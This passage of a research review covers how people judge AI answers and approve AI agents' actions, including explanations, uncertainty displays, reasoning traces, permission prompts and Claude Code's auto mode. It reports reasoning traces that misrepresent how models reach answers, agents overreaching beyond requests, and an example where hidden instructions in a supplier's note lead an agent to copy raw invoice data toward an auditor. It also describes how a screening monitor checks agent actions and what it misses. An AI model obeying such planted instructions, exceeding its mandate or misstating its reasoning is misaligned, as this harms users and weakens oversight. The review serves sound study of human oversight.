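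Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. On questions with sources, those who clicked answered correctly more often than those who did not, both when the assistant was wrong (37 per cent compared with 24) and when it was right (82 compared with 75). They also spent longer on each question (2.1 minutes compared with 1.1). If clicking caused the whole difference, each additional correct answer took roughly nine minutes of checking. Clicking may have helped less than that, since people who open links may also be more careful in other ways.

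An explanation may also discourage people from asking follow-up questions that might expose an error. When the answer was wrong and came without sources, 65 per cent of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if they had no explanation, but only 28 per cent did if they had one.

The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not always the case. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust even when they barely support the answer. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), users tend to trust text that contains references, even irrelevant or invented ones. Links therefore protect users who open them, but can mislead those who treat a link as proof.

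Kim and colleagues also found that people noticed when an explanation contradicted itself. One of Theta's answers claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 83 per cent of the wrong answers with consistent explanations and 70 per cent of those with contradictory ones. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not added the contradictions deliberately, so the difference could partly reflect the questions.

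### Statements of uncertainty

A language model can express doubt about a whole answer or about parts of it. Marking the doubtful claims in an answer could show users where to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people, none of whom worked in medicine. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of a model that was right on four of them. Participants could open links and search the web.

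One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a single score for the whole answer, which the model had estimated. A third saw a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words in red, based on the probability the model assigned to each word when generating it.

| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
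|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83 per cent | 52 per cent |
| The whole answer | 77 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Each claim | 82 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Each word | 89 per cent | 57 per cent |

No display reduced the acceptance of wrong answers. People who saw words marked in red agreed with the model significantly more often overall, and the data do not show that the increase depended on whether the model was right. In the paper's second set of estimates, people without uncertainty information accepted 47 per cent of wrong answers, which makes the displays look slightly worse. Accuracy and time per question did not differ significantly between the groups.

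People shown the diagram of claims searched the web on 25 per cent of questions, compared with 34 per cent for people without uncertainty information, and were less likely to open links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without outside help. That would be a benefit if it saved time or maintained accuracy with less effort, but the experiment found no time saving. Less outside checking could also be dangerous, as it is for operators, because the model that gave the answer also produced all the scores.

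Inaccurate confidence scores may explain much of this result. Language models are often overconfident, and the researchers deliberately did not select answers with accurate scores. A score that is high for both right and wrong answers cannot help people tell them apart. Wording may also matter. The paper cites an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong, while an impersonal phrase was less effective.

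Explaining an AI's uncertainty does not seem to change how confident people are in their decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. Their average confidence was 5.8, 5.7 and 5.8 respectively on a scale of 1 to 7, with no significant difference. People who saw the uncertainty explained were almost as confident when the AI was wrong (5.76) as when it was right (5.80). These ratings do not measure how many errors people caught, but they suggest that few people felt warned.

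### Displayed reasoning

Some language models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing the trace helps people who cannot easily solve the problem themselves. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI answered four of the eight correctly, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether its answer was right.

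There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer. The others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it:

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 per cent | 54.2 per cent | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 per cent | 54.0 per cent | 0.57 |
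| Summary of the trace | 66.0 per cent | 51.0 per cent | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 per cent | 58.0 per cent | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 per cent | 46.9 per cent | 0.54 |

The last column gives sensitivity calculated from the group averages. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not the answers are right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this conclusion. The trace led people to accept more right answers but no more wrong ones, so it improved sensitivity about as much as the two-sided arguments did. Unlike the trace, the two-sided arguments also led people to reject more wrong answers.

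That difference is uncertain because each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the fall from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent is roughly as large as its standard error. The fall does fit the pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, in which highlighting evidence for both possible answers led to less overreliance than highlighting evidence for one. An argument against the answer gives users something specific to check, much as people could use RoboLeader's reasons to identify which of the commander's messages to recall.

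How the reasoning is presented may matter too. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions generated by GPT-5 in six formats. Some were plain step-by-step reasoning, while others began with a plan or split the problem into smaller questions. The researchers planted a single error in some of the solutions and asked participants to find it.

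| Format | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution | Chose it as their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5 per cent | 7.7 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Smaller questions | 90.5 per cent | 20.8 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Plan, then steps | 57.1 per cent | 19.2 per cent | 26 per cent |

Participants did best with plain steps, but slightly more of them preferred solutions that began with a plan. They most often named the smaller-questions format as the best for locating errors, but that format produced the most false alarms. As with Short's weather icons, user preference is a poor guide to which display works.

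The comparison has weaknesses. Each person looked for errors in only one problem, so the gap in false alarms amounts to a few judgements. The researchers could plant errors in the factual questions for only two of the six formats, so the mix of problems people searched differed between formats. People also find a faulty step more easily when they are told that one may exist than when they are using the answer for something else.

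### Reasoning as a view of the process

Users may also believe that displayed reasoning shows how the model reached its answer. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked what they made of its explanations. Nine thought the explanations reflected, at least in part, how it had reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected that idea, and one said the system had learned to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find it useful.

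Palod and colleagues cite several studies showing that a model's reasoning trace need not match the computation that produced its answer, including Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Users often do not see the trace itself. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display what appears to be a summary of it. The displayed text can therefore be inaccurate because the trace misrepresents the computation or because the summary misrepresents the trace.

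Participants in the engineering-exam experiment were poor judges of whether an explanation showed how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the argument for the answer as helpful for understanding the AI's process in 83 per cent of cases, and the AI's reasoning trace in 56.5 per cent. A different model had written the argument after seeing the answer, so it could not have been a record of that process.

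A user can judge whether an answer is right by checking the facts and steps in its explanation, without knowing where they came from. The population figures revealed the error about Brazil, whatever had caused the model to make it. But a user who wants to know why the model gave an answer needs a faithful account, because the stated facts can be true without being the real reason, as in the earlier example of the detour and the fog.

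### Error detection and effort together

As with operator displays, a full test of these remedies has to measure both responses to wrong answers and effort, and include people who work without AI. The experiments described here compare as follows:

| Experiment | Responses to wrong advice | Effort, among the main results | People working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
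| Buçinca and colleagues | Yes | Rated difficulty | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Time | No |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Yes | Time | No |
| Palod and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Lim and colleagues | Errors in reasoning only | No | No |

Only Buçinca and colleagues meet all three conditions, and their results are encouraging. The AI made the task feel easier, and the think-first designs kept that benefit while reducing overreliance. But a single question about difficulty is a crude measure of effort. People who have to wait 30 seconds, or decide before they see the suggestion, may take longer even if they don't find the task harder.

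Kim and colleagues provide the clearest figures on time, but their experiment cannot show whether using an assistant that gives sources is still faster than finding the answer without an assistant. For a simple factual question, opening a linked page may take about as long as an ordinary web search. Links could save much more time when the answer draws on a long document and the link leads to the relevant paragraph.

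The AI in all these experiments was also wrong far more often than a good assistant would be. It was wrong on half the questions in the experiments by Kim, Villavicencio and Palod and their colleagues, and on a quarter in the one by Buçinca and colleagues. The experiments used models from 2024 and 2025 or simulated the AI, and newer models may make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to spot. None of the experiments measured how people respond to the first wrong answer after a long run of right ones.

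After rejecting a wrong answer, the user still needs a right one. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who judged an answer wrong gave feedback on the step where they saw the error, and the researchers recorded how often the model's next answer was correct. This measure suits long tasks particularly well, since a user who finds a mistake on page three of an analysis would usually rather have the assistant fix it than start again by hand.

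## User approval of AI agents' plans and actions

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools, for example to edit files, send emails or make payments. Users can ignore an assistant's wrong answer, but an agent may have already deleted a file or sent a message before they check its work. Developers therefore make agents stop at certain points to ask for the user's approval.

### Four settings

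An agent's settings determine when the user has a say:

| Setting | What happens | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before each action | Nothing happens until the user approves the command, edit or message | Management by consent |
| Ask only before risky actions | The agent does routine steps alone and stops before, say, a payment | Consent for risky actions, exception for the rest |
| Submit a plan first | The user approves or edits a plan, and the agent then carries it out | Consent for the plan, exception for its steps |
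| Act and report | The agent finishes the work and shows the result | Management by exception, in the loose sense |

An agent that acts and then reports does not wait for a veto. Users can interrupt it only if they are watching, so it is closer to level 7 on the ten-level scale of automation. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), current agents typically ask for confirmation only at the end.

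In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Users can edit its plan, must approve irreversible actions, and receive a summary at the end.

### Taking part in the plan, the steps or both

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether an agent does better when users take part in planning, execution or both. The study analysed data from 248 people, who each supervised six simulated everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card or booking flights. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those behind current agents. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action.

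There were four groups of about 60 people. One group let the agent do everything, one approved or changed each action, one could edit the plan, and one did both. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was correct. The table shows how often the agent got the right result, averaged over the three tasks of each kind:

| User's part | Flawed plans | Correct plans | All tasks |
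|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 per cent | 66 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Approving each action | 38 per cent | 68 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Editing the plan | 37 per cent | 57 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Both | 47 per cent | 65 per cent | 56 per cent |

The overall averages did not differ significantly, but users helped in some tasks and did harm in others. One flawed plan put two currency transactions in a single step, and the agent always left one out because it could take only one action per step. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan, and only 10 to 13 per cent did with editing, although the tutorial had explained this limit. Where the plan was already correct, users' edits made it slightly worse. In the alarm-setting task, success fell from about 92 per cent to 79 per cent.

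Having users approve each action helped most on the task of planning a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Success rose from about 5 per cent to only 22 per cent when users could step in.

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Of those who could not edit plans, 80 to 89 per cent trusted the plan with the missing transaction. The researchers count any trust in a flawed plan as a misjudgement, which is too strict in some cases. The agent repaid the credit card correctly 78 per cent of the time despite a flawed plan, so trusting that plan was reasonable. Editing plans or approving actions had no significant effect on general trust in the agent.

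Editing the plan also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and approving actions affected ratings of effort. The group that did both took so much longer that the researchers paid them for 40 minutes instead of the expected 30. Their success rate was only 2 percentage points higher than that of people who did neither.

### How often users approve

The best data on everyday approvals come from Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. By contrast, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code submitted.

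Many users avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic, about half of active users of the command-line version had set standing rules allowing certain commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Many of the rules allowed any script in a given programming language, which amounts to allowing almost anything.

Experience seems to change how users supervise agents. An Anthropic study found that experienced users more often let Claude Code work without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This is a shift from management by consent to management by exception. Experienced users may interrupt more because they watch closely, or only because the agent does more without their approval. Neither the approval rate nor the interruption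 rate measures how many errors they catch.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Prompts can also give users too little information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

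### Why approval rates are ambiguous

A high approval rate may mean that the agent is good or that nobody reads the prompts. Suppose that three users each receive 1,000 requests and approve 97 per cent of them:

| User and agent | Wrong requests | Wrong requests rejected | Right requests rejected | Wrong actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive user, fairly good agent | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
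| User who rejects at random, poor agent | 100 | 3 | 27 | 97 |
| Wary user, excellent agent | 1 | 1 | 29 | 0 |

The approval rate is the same in all three cases. The rejection rate for plans is also ambiguous. Anthropic interprets it as a sign that users examine plans more closely, which is plausible, but users may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds or want another approach.

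Researchers can separate these cases by planting errors, so that they know which requests a user should reject. They can then measure the share of planted errors that users reject, and mix in harmless requests to check whether users are just wary of all requests. This method does not measure how often the agent makes errors on its own, and the results apply to real errors only if those are about as hard to spot.

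### What people miss

Anthropic tested whether users would reject dangerous commands from an AI agent, using 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

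This is close to a test of a first failure, with far more participants than any of the air traffic control experiments. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the experiment may understate how carefully people protect their own files. People who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, which would explain part of the decline. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to replace most prompts with automatic checks.

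People catch more unsafe requests when such requests are common and the prompt shows what the action would do. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless by themselves. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, and the problem appears only in an earlier step.

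Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Sensitivity (d′) | Median time | Rated workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55 per cent | 92 per cent | 1.26 | 16 seconds | 27 |
| Exact action | 43 per cent | 90 per cent | 1.45 | 23 seconds | 32 |
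| Exact action, user's instructions and log of earlier steps | 33 per cent | 88 per cent | 1.60 | 39 seconds | 44 |
| Same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24 per cent | 86 per cent | 1.77 | 33 seconds | 43 |

The sensitivity figures, calculated here from the group totals, suggest that fuller prompts made people better at judging requests as well as warier. The difference between the last two rows is uncertain, because the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point fall in unsafe approvals to a 4-point rise. Summarizing the consequence did not help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each prompt.

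The best prompt took about 17 seconds longer than the plain one. For a user who receives 100 prompts a day, that adds about 28 minutes a day, which many people would avoid by approving without reading.

Errors are also easy to miss when the agent acts first and reports afterwards. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an agent that edited the code directly. In two of the six tasks, the code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, although the researchers had told them that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

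Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, so catching errors used up some of the time the agent saved. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the size of this difference is very uncertain.

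A better record of the agent's work may not be enough to help users catch its errors. In a first study of Magentic-UI with 12 people, 16 of 31 completed attempts at set tasks ended with a wrong result, even though users could edit the plan and approve risky actions. Most of these errors came from gathering information, such as overlooking part of a recipe site, and so involved no risky action to trigger a prompt. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

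### Ways to reduce the number of prompts

Because frequent prompts seem to wear down users' attention, developers have tried using fewer, for example by asking for a single approval of a whole plan. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that proposes a series of experiments, specifying the samples it may use, the method and a maximum number of injections. Once a person approves the plan, the agent works without further prompts, and software checks each step against the approved limits.

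This differs from the plans in the experiment by He and colleagues, where nothing stopped the agent from carrying out a step badly. Enforced limits would prevent an agent from using the wrong samples, but not from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right ones. A person using the paper's approval card still has to judge the plan itself and notice if the limits are too wide.

Another approach lets users set standing rules. Yan (2026) compared this with two alternatives in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. In another, a model screened the actions and sent ten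 to the user, including all seven that overreached. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60 per cent | 142 seconds |
| Model screens, user decides flagged actions | 10 | 54 per cent | 120 seconds |
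| User's standing rules | 10.9 | 40 per cent | 129 seconds |

Standing rules led to fewer prompts, but fewer overreaching actions were blocked, and the time saved compared with approving every action was not statistically reliable. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. They may have felt that setting rules had already protected them, although Yan did not test this.

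Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In every group, more than 80 per cent of those asked let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a call that a traveller might welcome even if they hadn't requested it. Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules.

A narrower standing rule reuses an approval only for similar actions, such as those that use the same tool and folder. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested such a design with 16 people and collected their ratings. A study of that size can show whether people like the design, but it provides little evidence about rare dangerous requests.

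Developers can also confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps its mistakes from damaging anything outside. Anthropic calls this safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability, and access to the internet or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that sandboxes protect users only if someone has configured them correctly. It considers screening actions by risk the only approach said to combine few interruptions with strong security, but reports that no product had adopted it. Claude Code's auto mode appears to use this approach, and became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026.

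In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project's own code without a check, but a second model screens commands and other actions that could do harm. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. If the model blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer way or ask the user.

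Anthropic initially found that auto mode blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by its employees that the company treated as harmless, and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses, the screening model detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode could be worse for people who carefully check every action.

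In the later experiment with planted commands, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 (89 per cent). The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

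Hossain and colleagues obtained a similar result with software that tracks where the data in each file came from. It detected 89 per cent of 120 planted violations, and blocking the actions it flagged reduced the share of harmful actions carried out by one agent from 43 to 5 per cent. In Yan's experiment, screening identified all seven overreaching actions, but users approved nearly half of them. Screening therefore seems to protect users better when it blocks an action than when it leaves the decision to them.

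Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. By then the user may not have looked at the work for hours, and must judge requests from an agent that has repeatedly tried to do things it should not. Anthropic's tests measured how many dangerous actions auto mode stops, but not how well users handle these requests.
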